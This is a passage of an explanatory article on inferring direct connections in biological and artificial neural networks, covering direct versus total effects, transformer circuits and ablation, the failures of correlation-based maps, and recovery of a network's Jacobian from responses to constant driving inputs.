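# Inferring direct connections inside neural networks from driven responses and sparse recovery

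## What counts as a direct connection in a neural network?

A neural network is a collection of simple units that act on one another through connections of differing strength. The term covers networks of nerve cells in animals and the artificial networks behind current AI systems, which are mathematical functions that run on computers. Each unit in an artificial network holds a number, its activation. A basic unit computes this number by multiplying the activations of the units that feed it by numbers called weights, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change from one input to the next.

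Researchers often want to know which units of a network act directly on which others. In biology, instruments give increasingly good access to what single units do, but the connections between the units often remain unknown (Timme and Casadiego, 2014, *Revealing networks from dynamics*). In an artificial network, the weights are known, but there are so many connections that a list of them explains very little. Physicists and neuroscientists built their inference methods for the biological case. Before asking what those methods could add in the artificial case, we need a definition of "direct connection" that fits both.

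### The definition

Casadiego, Nitzan and colleagues (2017), in *Model-free inference of direct network interactions from nonlinear collective dynamics*, consider n units whose states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ change over time. Leaving noise aside, unit i follows the rule

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The left side is the rate at which the state of unit i changes. The function Fᵢ is usually unknown and nonlinear. Casadiego and colleagues try to find only which variables xⱼ appear in it, not its form. Unit j acts directly on unit i if the partial derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the slope of Fᵢ as xⱼ changes with every other variable held fixed, is not identically zero.

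The word "identically" matters because a slope can be zero in some states of the network and nonzero in others. Suppose that dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₃. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₃, so unit 2 has a direct connection to unit 1, but an experimenter who tested it while x₃ = 0 would not detect it. A fourth unit that does not appear in the rule has no direct connection to unit 1, even if its activity closely follows unit 1's.

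This question is modest compared with the finer ones Timme and Casadiego list, such as a connection's sign, its time scale and whether it is linear. Casadiego and colleagues say their method works across very different systems because their question is modest.

Many artificial networks have no continuous time. In a feedforward network activity runs from input to output without loops, so one can number the units in such a way that each depends only on earlier ones:

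xᵢ = fᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The corresponding question is which xⱼ appear in fᵢ. The same test applies. We hold every other earlier unit fixed, change xⱼ, and see whether xᵢ can change.

### Direct and total effects

Holding the other units fixed is the hard part, and a chain of three units shows why it matters. If A feeds B and B feeds C, with B = 2A and C = 3B, then raising A by 1 raises B by 2 and C by 6. The total effect of A on C, over all routes, is 6 per unit of change in A. The direct effect is zero because A does not appear in the rule for C, so C does not change if an experimenter holds B fixed while raising A.

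If A also connects directly to C with weight −6, then C = 3B − 6A. The direct effect of A on C is −6, but the total effect is zero because the two routes cancel. Someone who raised A and watched C would conclude that they are unrelated. A total effect, whether zero or not, therefore does not show whether a direct connection exists.

In a linear network, the total effect of one unit on another is a sum over the routes between them, where each route contributes the product of its weights. The same is approximately true for small changes in a smooth nonlinear network. *Inferring sparse networks for noisy transient processes* uses this decomposition for dynamical systems, where total influence is the direct influence plus all the indirect ones. Most experiments on living networks measure total influence, because experimenters can stimulate one unit and record the others but can rarely hold all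 the units in between fixed.

Whether a connection counts as direct depends on which units are in the map. The researcher chooses what to treat as a unit, which can be a neuron, a group of neurons or a whole layer. Suppose A influences C only through B, but B is missing from the map, perhaps because no electrode recorded it or because the researcher chose coarser units. A's influence on C then counts as direct.

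### Wiring, joint activity and causal influence

People use "connectivity" for at least three kinds of map. A wiring map records which units have a physical link or, in an artificial network, a nonzero weight between them. A correlational map links units whose activity rises and falls together, and can be drawn without intervening in the network. A causal map links one unit to another when changing the first changes the second.

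The literature uses connectivity terms inconsistently, so they are a poor guide to what counts as a direct connection. Timme and Casadiego use "effective connectivity" for statistical dependence. *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* uses "functional" for correlations and reserves "effective" for causal relations. Other neuroscientists call causal links "functional". One has to check how a given study determined its edges.

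Correlations between units do not always match the direct links between them. Two units with a direct link may show little correlation if each also receives strong inputs of its own, and two units without one may correlate because a third drives both. Wiring also differs from causal influence. According to *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models*, anatomy constrains causal influence in the brain but does not determine it.

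The best test of that last point comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose wiring diagram is the most mature of any animal's. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the calcium activity of the rest. They measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons in 113 animals, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a response under a strict statistical test. The responses are total effects, and the responding neuron was on average 2.1 steps away from the stimulated one in the wiring diagram.

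More surprisingly, the test classed a large fraction of the directly wired pairs as not responding. A simulation based on the wiring diagram also explained none of the variation in response size across all pairs. Part of the reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules that diffuse to other cells without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* similarly finds that the communities in the worm's measured signalling differ from those in simulations built on its wiring, although its data sets contain different neurons.

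Because of how the networks behind today's language models are designed, their wiring diagrams are not enough to determine which connections are direct, even though the diagrams are complete and exact and artificial networks have no diffusing molecules.

### The transformer and its shared channel

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token position it keeps a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of the research. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a representation of the token and passes through a series of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. A final matrix then converts it into a score for every possible next token.

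Each layer contains attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get the inputs of a few thousand neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and uses a second matrix to turn the result back into 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream.

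No component overwrites the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream as a running sum. With aₖ for the output of the heads in layer k and mₖ for that of its MLP block, the stream after 12 layers is

h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂),

apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out. What the first layer added is still a term of the sum when the last layer takes the sum as its input. Researchers say that components "write to" and "read from" the stream, by which they mean no more than this addition and a multiplication by an input matrix.

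*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that every component can therefore, in principle, receive what any earlier component wrote, however many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues express such a link as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later component's input matrix. The link is absent only if this product is zero, which means that the later component's input matrix cancels everything the earlier one adds. Two heads can come close to this, since each head works with only 64 of the 768 dimensions, but trained matrices will hardly ever have a product of exactly zero.

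The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. In 792 of these, both heads are in the same layer, so they run in parallel and cannot affect each other. In each of the other 9,504 pairs (92%), there is a link from the earlier head to the later one. Each head reads the residual stream through three matrices, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies, so *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts 28,512 possible channels between heads.

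Position limits which components of a transformer can connect directly. Attention heads take input from the current and all earlier positions, whereas MLP blocks take input only from the current position (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). Information therefore cannot flow from a later token to an earlier one, and an MLP block's output at one token can reach another token only through a head. Within these limits, the answer to the physicists' question of whether two components are directly connected is "yes" for almost every pair.

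Counting only strong channels leaves far fewer connections. Wang scores each channel by how well the writer's directions line up with the reader's, and 1,051 of the 28,512 channels between heads stand out from others of their kind. Wang computes these scores from the weights alone and stresses that they describe which channels the weights permit, not how much each one carries on a particular text. Where a head attends depends on the text, so the same channel may carry a lot in one sentence and almost nothing in another.

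### Ablation and circuits

Researchers mostly find out which connections matter for a behaviour by intervening on the model. They first represent the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one component can enter another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is said to carry out one behaviour.

The basic intervention is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and measuring how the behaviour changes. The choice of replacement can affect the result. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results when they used zero, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They used that average instead, taken over similar sentences. A third option is to insert the component's output on a different input. Conmy,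 Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this option because, they argue, zeros and averages can both push a model into states that no real input would produce.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers test such a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still performs the task.

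Ablating a single head measures its total effect, since every later component then receives a changed stream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure direct effects. They run the model on one sentence but replace a head's output with its output from another sentence along chosen routes only, so that the change reaches the receiving component without passing through other heads. This corresponds to clamping B in the chain above. They let the change pass through MLP blocks and still call the effect direct, because only heads are units in their map. If MLP blocks were also nodes, part of the same influence would be indirect. More generally, Conmy and colleagues point out that the connectivity of the chosen graph defines which interactions are direct and which are mediated.

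Conmy and colleagues also automated the search. Their algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from an altered input. If the model's predictions barely change, it deletes the edge. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where a sensible completion is a number above 17, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The model's wiring is the same for this task as for the one with Mary and John, so those 68 edges could not have been identified from the wiring alone.

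How specific such a circuit is to its task seems to depend heavily on the choice of unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, once with heads and MLP blocks as units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208). With heads and MLP blocks, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. Yet ablating a different task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring components and 5.4 under another. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but the recurring neurons made up a median of only about 4% of each example's circuit. Partly for reasons like these, some researchers instead use "features" as units, which are directions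 in the space of activations that stand for some property of the input.

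## Why do maps built from correlations mislead?

Ablation requires control over the network, which experimenters rarely have over a brain. Recording is easier, so many maps of living networks are correlational, meaning they are based on recordings alone. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two units rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when a straight line fitted to the data doesn't help predict one from the other.

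### Correlation without a connection

Besides a third unit that drives both, a chain can make two units correlate without a direct connection. Take the two ends of a chain, A to B to C. Suppose that neighbours in the chain correlate at 0.9, that the relations are linear and that A reaches C only through B. The correlation between the ends is then the product of the two steps:

r(A,C) = r(A,B) × r(B,C) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

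The same product applies if B drives both A and C. A common driver and a chain can therefore produce the same three correlations, so a researcher cannot determine which is present using the correlations alone.

Researchers often turn correlations into a map by keeping every pair above some threshold. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* points out that this can give brain maps too many triangles, because the pair A–C, linked only through B, passes the threshold along with A–B and B–C. A well-known claim is that brains are "small-world" networks, in which a unit's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other and any two units are only a few steps apart. In a triangle, two neighbours of a unit are also neighbours of each other, so some of this clustering could come from the method.

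Raising the correlation threshold removes false links, but it can also remove true ones. In a long chain where neighbouring units have a correlation of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 links each unit to all those up to six steps away, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53. A threshold of 0.85 would leave only the true links in this chain. But if the same network also contains a weak direct connection with a correlation of 0.3, the higher threshold removes it, and any threshold low enough to keep it also keeps the false links.

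### Connection without a correlation

Correlations can also miss a direct connection when an indirect route cancels it, as in the earlier example where C = 3B − 6A and B = 2A. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes a medical example from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects are equally strong, taking the pill is uncorrelated with getting thrombosis.

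Recording the intermediate variable does not help here, because the pattern of dependence among the three variables also fits a graph in which the pill and thrombosis are independent causes of pregnancy. We can dismiss that graph because we know something about pregnancy, but a researcher with recordings from three unfamiliar neurons has no such knowledge.

How often this happens is less clear. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, because the direct coefficient α₁₃ and the product α₁₂α₂₃ along the indirect route must add up to zero (in the notation of *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, 2026). Many methods for inferring causes from data rely on the assumption, called faithfulness, that this does not occur. But recordings are finite, so an estimated correlation differs somewhat from the true one, and a near-cancellation can look the same as an exact one.

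In systems with feedback, cancellation may be normal. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) analyses a controller that keeps some quantity near a target despite outside disturbances, as a heating system keeps a room at a set temperature while the weather changes. The controller's output responds directly only to the gap between the target and the current value. When the target and the disturbance vary independently, the output's correlation with that gap is zero. Its correlations with the target and the disturbance, neither of which acts on it directly, are about 0.7 and −0.7. Only one of the system's direct links, from the output to the controlled quantity, shows up as a correlation. Nervous systems contain many feedback loops, though few are likely to be as clean as this one.

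### Partial correlation

The standard remedy for common drivers and chains is partial correlation, which measures how two units correlate once the others have been accounted for. To find the partial correlation of A and C given B, one predicts A from B with a straight line, predicts C from B in the same way, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With three units this comes to

r(A,C | B) = [r(A,C) − r(A,B) × r(B,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)].

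For the chain, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0 and the false edge disappears. The true edges remain, since the partial correlation of A and B given C is 0.67. With more units, inverting the correlation matrix corrects each pair for all the other units at once. A zero in the inverse means that the pair has no partial correlation.

Partial correlation still gives no direction, and it can create false edges. Suppose that A and C are independent and both feed B, with a correlation of 0.6 each. The plain correlation of A and C is correctly 0, but their partial correlation given B is (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or −0.56. If B is high while A is low, C is probably high, so fixing B makes A and C negatively correlated. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity in a two-layer multiplex network* warns brain researchers about this effect, known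 as Berkson's paradox. The right measure to use thus depends on how the units are wired, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

*Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates while correcting for widespread confounding* describes plain correlation as the current standard in brain imaging, even though researchers know that it picks up indirect links. One reason they have not switched to partial correlation is that earlier studies found it much less repeatable.

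### What measurement noise does

The zero for the chain also depends on a perfect measurement of B. Instruments that record neurons are noisy, and statisticians express the noise as reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from the true value. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give a formula from Kahneman (1965) for the effect of an unreliable control variable. If B has a reliability of 0.8, the squares and the product that involve B shrink by that factor:

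r(A,C | measured B) = (0.81 − 0.8 × 0.81) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.81) = 0.162 / 0.352 ≈ 0.46.

The false edge between A and C is back, and it is slightly stronger than the true ones, because the partial correlation of A with the measured B, given C, is now only 0.44. No threshold can therefore keep the two real connections in this chain and drop the false one. A reliability of 0.95 still leaves a partial correlation of 0.18 between A and C. At a reliability of zero, which is the same as not recording B, the full 0.81 returns.

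The size of this error depends heavily on how strongly the units correlate. If neighbours correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same noise in B would produce a false partial correlation of only 0.06.

When a shared cause is measured with noise, collecting more data makes a false link more likely to be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The two correlated at 0.49. Correcting for the recorded temperature removed the link, but correcting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, the false link was statistically significant 92% of the time. Larger samples raise this error rate because the partial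 correlation left by the noise doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so it becomes easier to distinguish from zero.

Artificial networks have an advantage here because researchers can read their activations exactly. But the problem returns if the map omits a unit such as B or summarizes it crudely, because the analysis then doesn't fully correct for B's influence.

### When the data are complete but the model is wrong

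Inferring connections from activity can go wrong even with unlimited, noise-free recordings of every neuron. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Das and Fiete show that even sophisticated methods remain biased toward linking neurons that are strongly correlated but not connected.

In one study, researchers simulated neurons arranged in a ring, all with the same pattern of connections to the rest. They varied the strength of all the connections together without changing the wiring diagram. According to Medical Xpress (*Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits ...*, 2020), the weakest setting resembled sensory circuits and the strongest resembled circuits for memory. With strong connections, the network formed activity patterns of its own and distant neurons became highly correlated. A wide range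 of methods for inferring connectivity then wrongly placed connections between these neurons.

Das and Fiete trace the error to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model that the method fits. For example, suppose B is the cube root of A, and C is the cube of B. A acts on C only through B, yet C always equals A. A method that assumes linear relations finds that A predicts C perfectly and B does not, so it links A to C and drops B, the real source. Recording more data only reinforces this mistake. A method that allowed for cubes could find the right connections, but nobody knows the exact form of the dynamics in a real brain, and Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable.

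Model mismatch biases the inferred connections when variables correlate strongly, because the fit can then use A to compensate for the model's errors about B. Fiete Lab writes in its summary, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, that "not only are correlations not causation, correlations hurt causation." Das and Fiete suggest that pushing the circuit far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input might reduce the bias, which is an early hint of why driving a network helps.

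Some evidence suggests that better models can reduce the mismatch without any intervention. In *Domain-adaptive matching bridges synthetic and in vivo neural dynamics ...*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated recordings, where the connections are known, and adapted it to unlabelled recordings from the mouse hippocampus. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored about 0.97 to 1.0 at finding direct connections, against 0.6 to 0.7 for classical methods. Even the classical scores are well above chance, so activity-based maps have some value despite the bias. But Sheng and colleagues know of only one data set from living animals with both recordings and known connections, and the journal eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete, so it is unclear how well the method would work in circuits whose connections are unknown.

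### Neurons that no one recorded

Most experiments also record only a small fraction of the neurons. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models ...*, examine models that explain a neuron's activity by its "tuning", meaning its response to a stimulus, and its "coupling" to the other recorded neurons. When unrecorded neurons make the activity of the recorded ones rise and fall together, standard fits attribute much of this shared activity to coupling, so they overestimate coupling and underestimate tuning. An earlier finding that neurons respond mainly to one another and only weakly to the outside world could partly reflect this error.

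In simulations, adding a term for the unrecorded neurons was not enough to correct the map, because many combinations of coupling, tuning and hidden influence then fit the data equally well. Thirty fits from different starting points gave similar but wrong values, rather than scattering among these combinations and revealing the problem. Agreement between repeated fits is therefore weak evidence that a map is right.

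The errors nearly disappeared when Sachdeva and colleagues combined the hidden term with a correct list of which connections were absent. Without the hidden term, even a correct list did not help. An experimenter has to infer the list from data, and in the simulations an inferred list worked less well but still reduced the errors. The usual shortcut, a fitting penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, did not remove the errors.

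Results on real recordings were mixed. The model with the hidden term and an inferred list gave higher estimates of tuning in monkey visual cortex and rat auditory cortex, as expected, but it also gave larger coupling coefficients, which the simulations had not predicted. A model that followed activity over time lowered coupling estimates in a second visual data set and changed little in the rat hippocampus. Coupling remained the largest influence in the cortical recordings after correction, so the earlier finding seems exaggerated rather than wrong. No one knows the true values in these animals, so the comparison shows only how much the estimates depend on the model.

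### Attention heads that are active together

One can test a correlational map of a language model by ablation. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) did this for groups of heads in three small models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The first two are ordinary ("dense") transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has 64 MLP blocks and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

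Xu ran each model on 2,000 inputs and measured how sharply each head focused by the largest attention weight it gave to any single position. Xu counted a head as "on" for the half of the inputs where it was most focused. Xu then fitted a statistical model that estimates the coupling between each pair of heads while controlling for all the others, much as partial correlation does, and grouped strongly coupled heads into clusters.

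Xu then ablated one promising cluster by setting the output of its heads to zero, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same number of heads. Damage meant higher loss (a measure of prediction error), lower accuracy and a lower score for the correct token. The table gives the change in loss. "Synthetic" inputs contain repeated patterns for the model to continue.

| Model and input | Heads in cluster | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random sets (mean) | Xu's verdict |
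|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural text (one group of inputs) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |

Removing any of the four clusters in the dense models did more damage than removing any of that cluster's random sets. In Pythia on natural text, the loss barely changed, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the correct token's score dropped sharply. Xu suspects that later parts of the model made up for some of the missing output.

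In OLMoE, clustering the heads over all the natural-text inputs together found nothing. Xu then sorted the inputs into four groups by which experts the router chose, and clustered the heads within each group. In one group, the clusters matched a known classification of heads by what they attend to. The match was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for ten random groupings of the inputs, and better than any of the ten, which would usually count as a real signal. Yet ablating the most isolated cluster improved the loss on that group's inputs, and improved it even more on the other inputs.

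This failure is a little less clear-cut than Xu suggests. Within the group, ablating the cluster lowered the correct token's score by 1.52, about three standard deviations more than ablating random sets did. Xu calls this the wrong direction, but the study's own criteria count a falling score as damage. The cluster still fails because the criteria also require the loss to rise. It may help the correct token while making the predictions worse overall.

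The passed tests also have weaknesses. With only five random sets, an unremarkable cluster would rank first one time in six, and a standard deviation estimated from five values is unreliable. OLMo's loss on natural text was 36 standard deviations above the controls mainly because those five controls happened to be very similar. For the synthetic inputs, the controls came from the same layers as the cluster, and the margins were only about two standard deviations. For natural text, Xu appears to have drawn the controls from the whole model, while the clusters were in the first few layers, so the much larger margins may partly reflect the greater importance of early heads. On the synthetic inputs, OLMo got only 1% of answers right before any ablation, so it had little ability for ablation to damage. Xu also used the known classification to choose the number of clusters and the candidate to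 test, which gave the procedure some help in finding good groups.

Even a clear pass on the ablation test would not show that the heads in a cluster are connected. OLMo's cluster on synthetic inputs was the most tightly coupled in the study, with average coupling among its heads nearly six times that between them and the rest. But all five heads are in the same layer, so they cannot act on one another, and any edge drawn between them on a map would be wrong. Their joint activity must come from the input they share. The ablation test shows only that the group matters for the model's predictions.

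Xu concludes that a cluster of co-active heads is a candidate circuit, which ablation has to confirm. That seems fair, and candidates are useful when a model has far too many possible groups of heads to ablate them all. Ablation can rule out false candidates, but it cannot recover a connection whose correlation has cancelled, because that pair of heads never becomes a candidate.

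## How does driving a network reveal its direct connections?

An experimenter who can drive a network can infer its connections from its responses instead of starting from correlations. They add a known input to some of the units, let the network settle, and record how much each unit's state has changed. These changes depend on both the input and the connections, so each experiment narrows down the possible connections. *Revealing physical interaction networks from statistics of collective dynamics* (Nitzan, Casadiego and Timme, 2017) turns this idea into a set of linear equations. The method needs no model of the units, and the recordings can be in any order.

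### From a drive to an equation

Nitzan and colleagues start from the rule dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) and add two terms:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) + ξᵢ + Iᵢ(m).

The term ξᵢ is random noise that averages to zero. Iᵢ(m) is the constant driving input that the experimenter chooses for unit i in experiment m, and it is zero for undriven units. The experiments run from m = 1 to M, and m = 0 is the undriven network.

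In each experiment, the experimenter records each unit's state many times and takes the average. We write zⱼ(m) for the average state of unit j in experiment m. The method uses only these averages and the drives as data.

The next step is to average both sides of the rule over the recording. On the left, the average rate of change is the final state minus the initial state, divided by the length of the recording. If the state stays within bounds, this shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer. The network does not have to be still. It can oscillate or behave chaotically, as long as its long-run averages hold steady. On the right, the noise averages out and the constant drive remains:

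0 ≈ (average of Fᵢ) + Iᵢ(m).

Nobody knows Fᵢ, but if the drive is small, a straight-line approximation around the undriven averages will do:

average of Fᵢ ≈ Fᵢ(z(0)) + Jᵢ₁[z₁(m) − z₁(0)] + … + Jᵢₙ[zₙ(m) − zₙ(0)].

Here Jᵢⱼ is the slope ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ at the undriven averages, and the table of these slopes is the Jacobian. If i and j are different units and Jᵢⱼ is not zero, j connects directly to i. The entry Jᵢᵢ describes how unit i's state affects its own rate of change, for example through decay.

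One unknown constant, Fᵢ(z(0)), is still in the way, and the undriven recording removes it. For m = 0 the drive and all the differences are zero, which leaves 0 ≈ Fᵢ(z(0)). Subtracting this from the driven case, and writing Δzⱼ(m) for zⱼ(m) − zⱼ(0), gives

−Iᵢ(m) ≈ Jᵢ₁Δz₁(m) + … + JᵢₙΔzₙ(m).

There is one such equation per experiment. Stacked on top of each other, they become

−Iᵢ ≈ Δz Jᵢᵀ.

Iᵢ is now the column of the M drives that unit i received. Δz is a table of measured changes, with a row for each experiment and a column for each unit. Jᵢ is row i of the Jacobian, which lists the n unknown slopes into unit i, and the ᵀ turns this row into a column.

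Once the network has settled, the drive on unit i must be offset by the unit's own decay and by changes in what it receives from other units. Only units that act on i directly appear in this equation. An ideal test for a direct connection would hold all other units fixed, but here the experimenter lets them change, measures the changes, and corrects for them.

The straight-line step looks doubtful for a network whose activity swings widely, because the average of a nonlinear function is not the function of the average. Casadiego Bastidas (2015), in *Network Dynamics as an Inverse Problem*, a doctoral thesis with a longer derivation of the same method, deals with this by comparing averages with one another. Suppose, for example, that Fᵢ contains the term x² and that x alternates between 1 and 3. The average of x is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of x² is 5. If a drive shifts both values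 up by 0.1, the average of x² becomes 5.41 and the square of the average becomes 4.41. The gap is 1 both times, so it cancels when the undriven average of x² is subtracted from the driven one. This leaves a change of 0.41, close to the 0.4 that the slope at x = 2 predicts. The gap would not cancel if the drive also changed how widely x swings.

### A chain of three units

Suppose that unit 1 feeds unit 2 and unit 2 feeds unit 3. Each unit has a self-decay of −1, and both couplings are 0.5:

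dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = 0.5x₁ − x₂

dx₃/dt = 0.5x₂ − x₃

Without a drive, all three units settle at 0. An experimenter who does not know these rules drives one unit at a time with a constant input of 1. (The chain is linear, so the drive does not have to be small.) With the drive on unit 1, that unit settles at 1, where its decay offsets the drive. Unit 2 then settles at 0.5 and unit 3 at 0.25. The three experiments give this table of changes:

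| Driven unit | Change in unit 1 | Change in unit 2 | Change in unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Driving unit 1 moves unit 3 by 0.25, although there is no direct connection between them. To find out what acts directly on unit 3, the experimenter writes down its balance in each experiment. Unit 3 received a drive only in the third:

J₃₁ + 0.5J₃₂ + 0.25J₃₃ = 0

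J₃₂ + 0.5J₃₃ = 0

J₃₃ = −1

The third equation gives the self-decay. Putting it into the second gives J₃₂ = 0.5, and the first then gives J₃₁ = −0.25 + 0.25 = 0. The experimenter has recovered the connection from unit 2 and found none from unit 1.

The raw responses in the table are total effects. For linear networks without loops, *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* gives the general relation between these and the direct effects. If W is the table of direct effects and T the table of total effects, then

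T = W + W² + W³ + … = (1 − W)⁻¹ − 1,

where 1 is the identity matrix and Wᵏ adds up all routes of k steps. In the chain, the only two-step route contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The experiments measure the sum over routes, and solving the equations undoes it. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data*, apply a later relative of this approach, "inverse sparse regression", to 788 human genes.

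Many studies of gene networks switch genes off or on and only list which other genes change. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that this captures only total effects. One shortcut is to draw an arrow for every response and then delete an arrow if it is weak compared with those along another route. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* proves that this does not always leave the right connections. The shortcut works for the chain above, but it can fail if unit 1 also acts on unit 3 directly, with a strength of 0.1. Driving unit 1 then moves unit 3 by 0.35, which is still less than the 0.5 of each step along the chain, so the rule could delete a real connection. Solving the equations instead recovers the direct connection's strength of 0.1.

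The equations also work when two routes cancel, a case where correlations fail. If the direct connection from unit 1 to unit 3 is −0.25, driving unit 1 has no net effect on unit 3. The first equation becomes J₃₁ + 0.5J₃₂ = 0, and since J₃₂ is still 0.5, the experimenter finds that J₃₁ is −0.25.

The same arithmetic applies to a feedforward artificial network with weights of 0.5, because a unit with a self-decay of −1 settles at the sum of its inputs.

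### Separate units and shuffled recordings

The three equations for unit 3 contain only the slopes into unit 3. The equations for unit 2 use the same table of changes, but with different unknowns and a different column of drives. One can therefore solve for each unit's incoming connections separately, and Timme and Casadiego note that a computer can do this for all units in parallel. Someone interested in a single unit can solve only that unit's equations, but still needs the responses of every unit that might act on it.

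The order of the recordings does not matter because shuffling them leaves their average unchanged. The recordings can be far apart in time or come from several runs under the same conditions. Experimenters can even record different units on different occasions, which they could not do to compute a correlation because that requires both units' values at the same moments. Nitzan and colleagues see a use for this in biology, where many measurements of gene activity cover either a whole system at one time point or a few genes at several time points.

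In Casadiego Bastidas's simulations of 30 FitzHugh–Nagumo oscillators, a simplified model of nerve cells, recording every 3 time units instead of every 0.1 had little effect on the quality of the map. Including the measured rates of change in the calculation, instead of setting their averages to zero as the derivation above does, also made little difference.

The experimenter can also drive several units at once, as long as the experiments differ enough. If the experimenter never drives unit 3 of the chain, unit 3 always moves exactly half as far as unit 2, so no calculation can determine whether unit 3 feeds back to unit 2. With n units, a unique solution requires n independent experiments, although Nitzan and colleagues use far fewer by looking for a solution with few connections.

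### What earlier methods required

Gardner and colleagues (2003) used the balance equation before Nitzan and colleagues did. In *Inferring Genetic Networks and Identifying Compound Mode of Action via Expression Profiling*, they applied it to nine genes involved in the response of the bacterium *E. coli* to DNA damage. They approximated the network near a steady state as dx/dt = Ax + u, where x holds the changes in the amount of RNA each gene produces, A holds the direct effects, and u is the drive. When the RNA levels are steady, dx/dt is zero, so Ax = −u, which is the balance equation in different notation. In nine experiments, they made the cells overproduce the RNA of one gene at a time, waited about five and a half hours for the levels to settle, and measured all nine RNAs.

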